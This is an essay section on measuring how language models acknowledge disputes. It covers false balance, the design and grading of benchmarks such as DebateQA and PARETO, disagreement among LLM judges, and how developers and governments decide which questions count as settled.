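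### Two ways to be wrong

A model can fail to mention a real dispute (under-acknowledgement) or present a settled question as disputed (over-acknowledgement). *DELPHI* and DebateQA scored models only on questions labelled as disputed, so they could detect only under-acknowledgement.

Including settled questions in a test makes it possible to measure the second error, which is treating a settled question as contested. The table shows four imaginary models, each tested on equal numbers of contested and settled questions. The balanced score is 100% minus the average of the two error rates.

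| Model | Under-acknowledgement | Over-acknowledgement | Score on contested questions only | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hedges | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Hedges too often | 5% | 40% | 95% | 77.5% |
| Usually tells them apart | 10% | 5% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Never hedges | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Without controls, the model that always hedges comes first and the one that usually tells the questions apart comes third. The balanced score corrects this, but it gives both errors equal weight. The developer of a medical service might worry more about invented disputes over vaccines, and the developer of a policy research tool about omitted disputes. Researchers should therefore publish both error rates.

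The two errors would also occur at different rates in ordinary use, because most questions people ask are settled. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate on both contested and settled questions, and 80 out of 1,000 questions are contested, which is about the share that *DELPHI* labelled highly controversial. The model would correctly describe 72 contested questions as disputed and wrongly describe 92 settled ones the same way, so more than half of its statements that something is disputed would be wrong.

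The accuracy of that calculation depends on the control questions. Hardly any model would hedge about how a reciprocating pump works, so controls of that kind would make over-acknowledgement look rare. Questions about vaccines or evolution are a harder test because the public argues about them, but an error rate measured on those questions would overstate how often a model invents disputes in everyday use.

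Researchers also have to decide what counts as an error on a control question whose answer is settled. A response could accurately say that the evidence for human evolution is overwhelming and that a substantial minority of Americans reject it. A judge who checks only whether the response mentions disagreement would mark it as over-acknowledgement. The grade should depend on whether the response misrepresents the evidence.

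### False balance, from newspapers to chatbots

Journalists have long made this mistake, often because they were trying to be fair. *A dangerous balancing act*, a 2019 essay, quotes the science writer Boyce Rensberger's view that balance in science reporting means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence", not giving each side equal space. Studies of news coverage have found that reporters gave climate sceptics equal time and created a false impression of scientific controversy over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, also found that coverage of the US president's September 2025 warnings about the painkiller presented the warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

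The review advises journalists to distinguish a debate among scientists from a disagreement between the evidence and a political claim. Both can occur on the same topic. For example, researchers may be unsure about one effect of a drug while a politician asserts another that the evidence doesn't support. A yes-or-no measure of acknowledgement gives a response the same credit whether it describes the scientists' debate or the conflict between the evidence and the politician's claim.

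In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) show more false balance when a user doubts the science. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Cheon kept each question the same but made the user's accompanying remarks neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. A judge scored the responses from 0 to 3 for false balance and for fidelity to the scientific consensus. False balance stayed near the bottom of the scale and fidelity near the top, with almost no change across the four kinds of remark.

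Finer measures did show a change, but in the opposite direction from the one Cheon expected. On climate questions, strong scepticism nearly tripled the rate at which Llama used language asserting the consensus, from 0.066 to 0.185. Its use of hedging and false-balance phrases did not increase significantly. An independent judge compared pairs of Llama's responses to the same question and found the response to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen's responses changed less, and Mistral's hardly changed at all.

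Cheon blames the coarse scale for missing this. That seems right for fidelity, because a score near its maximum has little room to rise. On false balance, however, the judge and the phrase counts agree, so the judge's flat scores probably mean there was little false balance to find. The 0 to 3 scores alone could not show that one flat result was accurate and the other was not.

The results also depended on the topic and the length of the conversation. Strong scepticism made Llama correct climate myths more assertively but vaccine myths slightly less assertively. Over five turns of mounting scepticism about climate change, Llama's average assertiveness barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 points while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. Controls using only single questions about climate change would have missed both the weaker answers on vaccines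 and the weakening of factual statements over several turns. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a better guide to designing tests than to how current models behave.

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that models covered fewer perspectives on subjective questions when the user had revealed a belief. They broke people's written answers into separate claims and measured how many of those claims a model's response covered. *DELPHI* and DebateQA ask models questions without any information about the user, so their scores may overstate how well the same models would acknowledge a dispute to someone who has already taken a side.

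### When two measures disagree

If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses this example to explain convergent validity, and adds that the scores should also be distinguishable from measures of other abilities. Tests of acknowledgement would have trouble showing convergent validity.

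Suppose one user asks a model for an essay supporting school vouchers, and another asks for an essay opposing them. The model tells each user only that vouchers are a complex issue on which people disagree. DebateQA's judge would give each response full credit for Dispute Awareness, and *VAL-Bench* would count the pair as consistent because the model stayed neutral both times. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, a strict grader would fail the pair because neither user got an essay.

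Some of these conflicts are about measurement, where people agree on what a good response would be but get different results when they check for it. In others, they agree on what the response contains but want the model to behave differently.

| Disagreement | What it is about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase count finds no acknowledgement, but a judge does | Measurement | Having people read the response |
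| Two judges grade a vague "people disagree" answer differently | Measurement, if the instructions specify how much detail is needed | Checking the grades against the instructions |
| One test rewards equal help for both sides, another a constant stance | What a model ought to do | A decision about the model's role |
| One test credits a response for treating evolution as disputed, another penalises it | What a model ought to do | A decision about which definition of "contested" to use |

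Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about fairness in computer systems. Researchers have argued at length over whether a fair system should treat similar individuals alike or treat groups alike. This is a debate about values, although they usually frame it as one about mathematical definitions, and the mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part. The choice between *VAL-Bench*'s consistency and Anthropic's even-handedness is also partly about values, so more data about either score would not show which one a developer should prefer.

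Measures that agree may share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note that a tool predicting reoffending from arrest records would probably agree with other tools that use arrests, although arrests are a poor record of who commits crimes. Two tests that contain only disputed questions would likewise tend to agree, because constant hedging scores well on both.

### Phrases, length and the user's request

Counting phrases is quick and repeatable, but it is a weak guide to what a response tells the user. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes tests of hedging on controversial and settled topics. One part looks for subjects on which a model is overconfident, using questions such as what caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations. A program marks a response as unhedged if it contains no hedging words. The response "Invaders probably caused the collapse" would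 pass because it contains "probably", though it mentions no other explanation. The response "Historians are divided between drought, invasion and revolt" might fail, depending on the word list, even though it describes the dispute.

Length is harder to separate from acknowledgement, because a longer response can explain more of a debate. Among the six DebateQA models in the previous section, average length has a correlation of −0.97 with Perspective Diversity, where lower scores are better, and 0.71 with Dispute Awareness. Six models are too few for firm conclusions, but a score that follows length as closely as Perspective Diversity does here adds little information beyond a word count. LLM judges can also favour responses for their length or style, so asking a judge to grade coverage may not remove the problem.

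The options in a prompt can also affect the results. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o often picked one of the two answers when the prompt did not mention neutrality, so they offered a neutral option in their main tests. The rate of neutral answers in such a test shows how often a model chooses a neutral option when given one, which may be more often than it would mention without prompting that people disagree.

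A low score can also be appropriate because of what the user requested. A user may have asked for an essay arguing only for a carbon tax, so a test that treats every missing counterargument as under-acknowledgement penalises the model for following the request. But the same essay would mislead someone who had asked whether a carbon tax is a good idea. If scores are averaged across both kinds of prompt, the result depends partly on how many of each the researchers included.

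The case for a caveat is stronger when a user asks for a persuasive essay on a claim that the evidence contradicts, such as that vaccines cause autism. Readers of the essay might not know that the user asked for only one side. Developers could reasonably disagree over whether the model should add a correction or decline, and calling either choice a failure of acknowledgement would hide that disagreement.

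### Judges that apply different standards

An LLM judge can assess the meaning of a whole response, which a phrase count cannot, but two judges with the same instructions may apply different standards. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* tests models for political even-handedness. In an appendix, it compares GPT-5's grades with Claude Sonnet 4.5's on a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders' even-handedness results differed most for Meta's Llama 4, so Anthropic reviewed the responses by hand.

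GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses even though one of them only said that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, without engaging with the request. It also passed some pairs in which both users got help but one argument was noticeably better developed or supported. Claude failed these pairs. Anthropic suggests that the two models weighted parts of the grading instructions differently. The comparison is not exact because Claude's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and GPT-5's came from its written output, so Anthropic could not fully match their cutoffs.

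Claude's stricter grades seem closer to what a user would want, since a vague remark that people disagree doesn't much help someone who asked for an argument. But the same remark could reasonably earn credit on a test of simple acknowledgement. The disagreement between the judges therefore matters more for even-handedness than for Dispute Awareness, and a judge may be reliable for only one of them.

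Judges can also be less neutral than the models they grade. Radharapu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions where people disagree. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but took sides much more often when they judged arguments for the two positions. This task differs from grading acknowledgement, because each argument supported only one side and one may have been better written. Still, a judge that favours one position may grade responses that lean towards it more leniently. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges are also inconsistent when they grade the same material more than once.

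### Accepting more than one grade

Researchers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its grades with human raters' grades, which they combine into one grade per response and treat as correct. This works poorly when more than one grade is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the problem begins earlier, when researchers make each rater choose a single grade. A rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are defensible has to pick one, and the recorded grade doesn't show that the other was acceptable.

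One proposal is to let raters mark every grade they consider reasonable. These grades form the rater's response set. Suppose 100 people grade whether the remark "this is a complex issue and people see it differently" acknowledges a dispute. The table compares these people with two imaginary judges, each of which grades the remark many times. When forced to choose one grade, people who would accept either pick "yes", while Judge A picks "no".

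| | Accepts only "yes" | Accepts only "no" | Accepts either | Picks "yes" when forced | Finds "yes" acceptable | Finds "no" acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Judge B | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Judge B matches people's forced choices perfectly, while Judge A is far off. With response sets, Judge A matches perfectly, but Judge B's answers don't reflect that most people would also accept "no". Guerdan and colleagues measure the difference by summing the squared gaps for each grade, so lower scores are better. Judge A scores 0 and Judge B scores (0.8 − 0.8)² + (0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.25.

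Their model separates three sources of variation in recorded grades:

recorded grades = *F* × *E* × *θ*

Here *θ* is the share of raters who would accept each set of grades after careful thought. *E* is a table of probabilities for slips, such as a rater overlooking a grade they would have accepted. *F* is a table that describes how raters choose one grade from the set they accept. Many combinations of *θ* and *F* can produce the same recorded grades, so forced choices alone cannot show which grades raters found acceptable.

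In experiments with nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as factual consistency, relevance and toxicity, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual checks could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. They measured how often a judge made the same decision as people about which outputs to block, and how accurately it estimated the share of outputs with a given property. Researchers who report an acknowledgement rate are also estimating a share of this kind.

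The usual checks sometimes worked. On one language-inference task, the judge that ranked first on a standard agreement measure also gave the most accurate estimates. But when judges rated the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one common measure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

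These figures show how large the problem could be, not how large it is. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues did not know which other grades the raters would have accepted. They simulated a range of possibilities based on how the models behaved when asked for both kinds of rating. The key quantity was the chance that a rater who chose the negative grade would also have accepted the positive one. For fluency, this ranged from about 10% to 53% among the models. The researchers also assumed that raters resolve their uncertainty in similar ways, which may not hold for people with strong views on an issue.

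Guerdan and colleagues recommend different remedies depending on the data available:

- If researchers are still designing the task, they should tell raters how to handle uncertain cases, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe".
- If they can't remove the ambiguity, they should collect response sets and compare judges on those.
- If they already have forced choices, they should collect both kinds of rating for a small subset. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete data.
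- If they have only forced choices, they should compare the full distributions of human and judge grades. The KL divergence of the judge's grades from the human ones often worked best, while reversing the direction did not work as well.

Response sets would help explain the difference between GPT-5 and Claude. If both models accepted either grade for a vague response, they would differ only in how they choose when forced. If GPT-5 accepted only a pass and Claude only a fail, they would be applying different standards, and Anthropic would still have to decide which one it wanted. In the table, half the raters accept either grade, 30% accept only "yes" and 20% accept only "no". Some of the raters who accept only one grade may disagree about what users are owed.

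Annotators would probably agree more if they had a precise instruction, such as to give credit only to responses that describe at least two positions. Researchers would still have to justify that rule, just as they have to justify rules for labelling contested questions.

### Effects on developers and users

Developers tend to improve whatever a test measures. Jacobs and Wallach describe how some US school districts rated teachers by their pupils' test scores, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test. A developer trying to raise a model's score on disputed questions could get most of the gain by training it to add a sentence such as "opinions differ" to every response. Users would then find it harder to tell which disputes were real, because the sentence would appear in answers about evolution as well as abortion.

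In an experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), people who read falsely balanced news articles about climate change came to think that scientists agreed less than they do. An earlier experiment cited there found that such articles also reduced acceptance of climate change and support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In that experiment, climate misinformation affected conservatives most and had no effect on liberals, so an average would have understated the effect on conservatives.

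Explaining beforehand how false balance misleads people neutralised the effect of the articles. Telling people about the scientific consensus worked even better, although in another experiment misinformation cancelled out the benefit. If people react similarly to chatbot responses, a response that mentions doubts about climate science would do less harm by also stating how strongly scientists agree. But a correction may not undo all the harm. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites evidence that repeated exposure to falsehoods can shift people's attitudes even when fact-checks improve their knowledge.

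*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) studied two ways for journalists to give each side weight in proportion to its evidence. They can invite more defenders of the consensus than deniers to a discussion, or warn the audience about false balance beforehand. A chatbot could do something similar by giving more space to the better-supported view or stating that the two sides are not equally credible. Most current scores would not distinguish these responses from one that gives both views equal weight.

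All of this evidence is indirect, because people read a news article differently from a reply to their own question. They can ask a chatbot to explain itself, and they may trust it more or less than a newspaper. The PARETO study found that people usually approved of a response only slightly less when it included the other side, but someone can approve of a response without trusting it or learning anything true from it.

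A change in belief is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the question is settled. In the experiment on Reddit dilemmas, people who saw that others were divided changed their verdict or lost confidence more often than a control group. Lower confidence may be good for someone who had assumed that everyone agreed about a difficult personal dilemma, but it would be bad for someone who had correctly believed that vaccines don't cause autism.

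## Who counts as a legitimate side?

Researchers have to let someone decide whether a question is settled, because the answer affects whether a response should leave its reader less confident. When they build a test, they choose the annotators, the sources of viewpoints, the number of sides and the authority that rules on borderline cases. Each choice includes some views and excludes others, often without explanation.

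### The people who supply the labels

Sun and colleagues consider controversy inseparable from its social and cultural context, so they chose annotators for *DELPHI* who had spent years in English-speaking Western Europe, which in practice mostly means the UK or Ireland. But these annotators had to rate controversy across the whole "Western world". Whether the state should pay for everyone's healthcare is a far more heated question in the United States than in the UK, so a British annotator had to guess how Americans would react or leave them out. A question about caste quotas in Indian universities would probably fall below the cutoff, although it divides India sharply.

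The annotators also saw only questions that had passed earlier filters. All of them came from a set that Quora released in 2017, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the site's users may not represent the full range of controversy. GPT-3.5 then flagged 11.4% of the sampled questions as harmful, a category that included violence, self-harm and sexual content. This step may have removed some questions that belong in a test of this kind, for example about assisted dying or pornography.

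OvertonBench and PARETO recruited only people in the United States, which is reasonable for a service with American users. But if no participant holds a viewpoint that is common in Nigeria or Japan, that viewpoint cannot appear in OvertonBench's results, and a model could leave it out and still get a perfect coverage score.

A global panel would raise the same problem. A panel matched to the world's population would draw about a third of its members from India and China, while one with the same number of people from every country would give Iceland as much weight as India. The right population depends on who will use the model and for what, so a score means little unless researchers report the population with it.

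### The same dispute in another language

Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russians credit Alexander Popov. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages, and analysed 75,896 responses collected in June 2026. Only 4.6% of the responses named one person as the inventor and mentioned no rival, so the models did well on a simple measure of acknowledgement.

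Which rivals they named depended on the language of the question:

| Claimant | Language | Increase in how often models named the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | Russian | 37 percentage points |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 19 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 15 |
| Philipp Reis (telephone) | German | 14 |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 11 |

The models named Popov in 85% of responses to questions asked in Russian and in about half of responses to those asked in other languages. Marconi, Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers appeared in nearly every response, whatever the language. After adjusting for response length, national commemoration and other factors, Guey and colleagues found that asking in a claimant's own language raised the odds of a mention by 80%. A claimant otherwise named half the time would then be named about 64%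 of the time.

The models nearly always answered in the language of the question, so the study cannot separate the effect of reading Russian from that of writing it. A user would notice no difference between the two. A researcher who tested only in English would miss the change, and on a yes-or-no measure, a response that mentions Popov would score the same as one that mentions some other rival. Stray cites a similar finding about territory, in which models assign Nagorno-Karabakh to different countries depending on whether the user asks in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

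The language effect was larger for claimants whose countries honour them more, for instance with holidays, banknotes or statues. Guey and colleagues describe the Soviet campaign to make Popov the inventor of radio as a textbook case of using commemoration to manufacture credit. The association makes it plausible that a government can help create a side in a dispute and that models will later repeat that side to people who speak the country's language, but it doesn't prove that such campaigns change what models write.

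### What a trusted domain certifies

Some researchers collect viewpoints from documents instead of asking people. For DebateQA, Xu and colleagues used only web pages whose addresses end in .edu, .gov, .org, .info or .pro, which they treated as trustworthy. They acknowledge that anyone can register a .org, .info or .pro address, but consider the content on such sites generally professional and informative.

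Their own illustration of the method suggests that this is not enough. It uses the question of how crop circles form, and its sources include a page from a university's .edu address. One answer is "Crop circles are signs left by extraterrestrial beings", and another attributes some circles to natural phenomena. There is no good evidence that extraterrestrials made any crop circles, and in 1991 two Englishmen, Doug Bower and Dave Chorley, showed reporters how they had been making them with planks and rope since the 1970s.

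The illustration doesn't identify which page the claim came from, or whether it survived into the final dataset, but it is easy to see how such a claim could get through every step:

1. A university page describes the extraterrestrial theory in order to reject it.
2. GPT-4, which Xu and colleagues told to extract as many diverse points of view as possible, lists the theory as one of them.
3. GPT-4 then writes an answer arguing for that point of view.
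4. Annotators check that the answer is grounded in the documents and takes a particular perspective. Neither check asks whether the answer is true.

The annotators also removed hate speech, incitement to violence and dangerous misinformation such as unsound medical advice. A false belief about crop circles is harmless enough to pass this filter. An .edu address at best identifies the institution that published a page, and institutions publish folklore, student essays and accounts of other people's mistakes.

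DebateQA's Perspective Diversity metric then gives the claim about extraterrestrials as much weight as any other, regardless of evidence or popularity, so a response could improve its score by arguing for it more fully. Xu and colleagues think responses should reflect how prevalent each view is rather than balance views artificially, but their metric doesn't measure this.

The filter also excludes some legitimate views. Xu and colleagues warn that the perspectives they collected are probably skewed towards mainstream positions with institutional backing, and that marginalised and non-Western views may be missing. A lobbying firm can register a .org address for a few dollars, but a fishing community that opposes a dam may have no website.

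Xu and colleagues excluded some answers for moral reasons. They say they would remove an answer advocating segregation on grounds of racial superiority, even though people have held that view. Most readers would agree, but it means three annotators had to decide which views violated "moral codes and human ethics", and people elsewhere might decide differently.

### Choosing the issues and the sides

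Stray and colleagues chose PARETO's 20 issues themselves, guided by an earlier study of political slant and by national surveys of the problems Americans consider most important. For each issue, they searched past polls for a "canonical question" that captured the main disagreement, then divided participants by their answers. This ties the sides to established opinion research, but a model's handling of a dispute can't be tested this way until the dispute has appeared in national polls.

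On abortion, the two sides were people who answered "legal in all/most cases" and people who answered "illegal in all/most cases". As with gun control, positions in between don't form a separate side, so someone who would allow abortion only in the first three months could be counted on either side.

Stray and colleagues write that the definition behind PARETO extends to more than two groups, and that researchers could make approval proportional to each group's size instead of equal. Stray had earlier argued that an issue has as many sides as there are groups with major positions in the debate, but that researchers could probably consider only three to five when they collect ratings. This approach still requires someone to decide which positions are major.

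### Four ways to draw the line

Researchers could count a view as a legitimate side because many people hold it, a meaningful share of experts support it, reliable publications discuss it, or its holders have a lot at stake. The table applies these criteria to four views, using rough judgements that assume a US audience.

| View | Popularity | Expert support | Published sources | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
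| Humans have always existed in their present form. | Admit | Exclude | Exclude from an account of the science | Admit in a debate about school curricula |
| Volcanic eruptions played a major part in killing the dinosaurs. | Exclude | Admit | Admit | Exclude |
| A dam should not be built because it would flood our village. | Exclude | Does not apply | Admit only if someone has reported it | Admit |
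| The Earth is flat. | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Usually exclude |

All four cutoffs exclude the view that the Earth is flat in ordinary circumstances, but they give different results for other views. Popularity is the easiest to measure where polls exist, but it fails for subjects that most people have never considered. Only a cutoff based on stakes reliably includes the villagers, but stakes have no obvious unit. Researchers would have to compare the loss of a home with, say, a small rise in everyone's electricity bill.

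Wikipedia's editors have the most practical experience with this kind of cutoff. Their neutrality policy asks them to represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. They call this due weight. How many editors or members of the public hold a view doesn't affect its weight. Editors should be able to name prominent supporters of any view held by a significant minority. A view held by only a tiny minority generally doesn't belong in the main article on the subject, even if it might be true. The article on the Earth therefore does not discuss modern flat-Earth belief, which has its own article.

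Proportional weight depends heavily on who is counted. Suppose a model writes 300 words on whether humans evolved and gives the "present form" answer space in proportion to its support in the 2014 surveys. That answer would get six words based on the survey of scientists, but 93 based on the survey of US adults.

Stray's definition of neutrality draws on Wikipedia's policy but changes the test of significance. A position matters if many people hold it, or perhaps if it is consequential for many people. The result depends on context, as Stray illustrates with the flat Earth:

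- Most users should get a plain answer, because it would be tiresome to hedge about such a well-supported fact.
- A user who believes the Earth is flat should see the best arguments for that belief, in the hope that the arguments against it prove more convincing. Stray thinks it would be disrespectful to leave the user's perspective out.
- If an important policy debate turned on the shape of the Earth, perhaps everyone should see the flat-Earth arguments.

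A context-dependent rule makes some sense for a chatbot, which can adapt its answer to each user, whereas an encyclopedia shows every reader the same article. But the rule also complicates testing. "Is the Earth flat?" would no longer have a single correct label, because the appropriate response would depend on what the user had already said. Giving a user the best available case for a false belief may also leave them more convinced of it, a risk that Stray doesn't measure.

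### What developers and governments treat as settled

Companies that train models also have to decide which questions are settled. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public guide to how its models should behave, asked them to describe significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and to give each view attention in proportion to its support. This closely resembles due weight. The guide made an exception for clear violations of fundamental human rights, which models should call wrong instead of presenting as open to debate.

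OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 revision, which organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty requires a model to report the evidence accurately, but this requirement doesn't determine whose agreement settles a question. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the revision with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. Deciding whether a borderline question is contested is one such hard case.

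Anthropic's constitution for Claude instead uses empirical or moral consensus as its test, and calls for plain statements where the evidence is clear, even if some people won't welcome them. This separates evidence from values more sharply than a rule of proportional support does. But it doesn't specify how much agreement makes a consensus, or whether a moral consensus has to include people outside the countries where most of Claude's users live.

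In July 2025 the White House issued an executive order setting two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They should also be ideologically neutral, so developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and associates it with concepts including unconscious bias and systemic racism.

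Supporters can cite the order's own example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. That was a factual error, which the truthfulness principle covers. The list of concepts is harder to defend as neutral. Researchers disagree about how far systemic racism explains differences between groups in the United States, as does the public. Classing the concept as dogma therefore takes a position, as would requiring models to assert it. The order also matters outside government offices. Stray and colleagues report that AI companies have responded to it by tuning their models against various neutrality evaluations.

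| | Main standard for what to present as open | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 guide) | Significant views, in proportion to their support | Which sources are reliable |
| Anthropic | Lack of empirical or moral consensus | Whose consensus, and how much agreement |
| US executive order | Incomplete or contradictory reliable information, and ideological neutrality | Who decides what is ideological |

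OpenAI has also compared its rules with public opinion. Participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and a reasoning model ranked the same four according to the Model Spec. OpenAI reported that the rankings matched about 80% of the time. The differences included political content and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which are among the subjects where it matters most who counts as a side. The 80% may be too high because, as OpenAI notes, the reasoning model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

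In March 2026 OpenAI explained that its models follow a chain of command and don't decide for themselves which instructions are good for society, because training them to do so would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason for restraint, but a developer that trains a model to treat abortion as an open question and slavery as a closed one has still made a moral judgement about both.

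### Experts or the public?

The case for deferring to experts is strongest when somebody profits from confusion. By the early 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 US tobacco companies placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to fund more research. For decades afterwards they paid for and publicised work that emphasised uncertainty. One of them, Brown & Williamson, described this strategy in a 1969 memo as "Doubt is our product."

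If researchers had used a poll to label test questions in 1960, they might well have marked "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" as contested. Deferring to experts would have worked better, but only if the researchers had asked what most of the relevant specialists concluded. Tobacco companies could always find some scientists who disagreed, so a rule that treats a question as open whenever qualified people dispute it would have let the companies keep this one open. In 1964, an expert committee convened by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

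But experts can agree on something false. In the early 1980s most doctors thought stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, proposed that the cause was a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and met widespread scepticism. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacterium, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize. A test that followed expert consensus in 1984 would have penalised a model for mentioning the theory that turned out to be right.

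Deferring to the public would not have made Marshall and Warren a legitimate side, since most people had never heard of the bacterium. Counting publications would have helped a little, because the two had described their findings in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. Evidence that other specialists could check vindicated them. The tobacco companies, by contrast, kept calling for more research whatever the research found, which is a useful warning sign but much easier to see afterwards than at the time.

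Researchers can limit the damage from a mistaken consensus by dating their labels. Sun and colleagues suggest giving every controversy label an expiry date and keeping a history of annotators' judgements. Graders could also allow a response to mention a serious minority hypothesis, as long as the response accurately states how little support the hypothesis has. Under that rule, a model answering in 1984 could have described the bacterial theory without claiming that doctors were evenly divided.

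Experts can also be unrepresentative, which is a different fault from being wrong about evidence. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. The classification rested partly on a moral judgement, and the people it described had little say in it. Similarly, an economist who knows how a carbon tax affects emissions has no special authority to decide how much today's drivers should sacrifice for future generations.

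The argument for deferring to the public is therefore much stronger on questions of value. Citizens have equal standing to decide what they want from their government, and a model that treats a widely held political view as illegitimate denies some of them that standing. But public disagreement can be manufactured too. Stray concedes that an adversary could make a position look more popular than it is, for example by planting text in a model's training data.

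The most defensible default is to ask experts what the evidence supports and ask the public what it values. Many questions need both, such as "Is nuclear power safe?" The answer depends on accident rates, which specialists can estimate, and on how much risk is acceptable, which they cannot settle for everyone else. A single label of "contested" or "settled" doesn't show which part is in dispute.

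### Equal people and unequal views

Stray defends including opposing views without claiming that they are equally good. In this account, fairness comes from "the equal dignity of the people who hold them". Even if a reader is certain that one answer on the war in Gaza is right and another reprehensible, Stray would still ask whether people on both sides feel that a response represents them fairly.

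There is also a practical argument. Stray draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that factions in a democracy have incompatible goals and should treat one another as adversaries, not as enemies to destroy. If a society excludes people with repugnant views from ordinary politics, the conflict continues and may turn into a contest of force. Some professional mediators take a similar approach, which they call multi-partiality. They try to favour every party equally, without implying that every party is right.

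One reply is that respect for a person doesn't determine how much space that person's view should get. A doctor can respect a parent who believes that vaccines cause autism and still say plainly that vaccines don't. If the doctor withholds a clear answer because the parent seems unable to cope with disagreement, that could even be condescending.

Approval can also conflict with accuracy. If one side approves only of responses that treat global warming as doubtful, a developer can raise that side's approval by making the response less accurate. Stray expects participants who value accuracy to mark down an answer that omits important evidence, which would limit this problem. But participants have to notice the omission first, and those who have been misled are the least likely to notice it.

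PARETO largely avoids the problem because its issues depend on values. For example, it covers support for carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing. The argument from dignity is persuasive when limited to such issues. It justifies giving opponents of a carbon tax a fair hearing, but not telling users that climate scientists are undecided.

Equal treatment may also be unfair when the sides have very unequal power. Stray accepts this and thinks fairness can sometimes require more than neutrality. Giving every group equal approval helps small groups, but only if someone has already recognised them as sides.

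### If full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, reject the idea that a correct choice of sides could make a model fully neutral. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why nobody can achieve it:

- The ideal of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
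- The midpoint between left and right is a political position too, held by moderates.
- Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
- Observers can't verify neutrality, because they can't know a decision-maker's true intent or predict all the consequences of a decision.

They also describe technical obstacles to neutrality. People with opinions produce the training data and rate the responses, and because a model's output varies at random, a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a biased answer.

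Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. For example, a model could refuse to answer, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and disclose its bias. Developers could also leave neutrality to the market by letting users choose among models with different leanings. Each option has a drawback. Refusing to answer treats all views alike but tells the user nothing. Presenting all reasonable views is informative, but someone has to define "reasonable", a term they take from the political philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left it vague.

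The argument refutes the idea that a response is neutral because it sits in the political centre. It does less damage to Stray's definition, which measures approval on each side and needs no central point. Stray also agrees that AI systems cannot be free of values, and defines neutrality as a fair way of handling competing demands. The objection that silence helps the stronger side is about outcomes. A referee who applies the same rules to both teams is neutral even if the better team wins, although the weaker team may reasonably question who wrote the rules.

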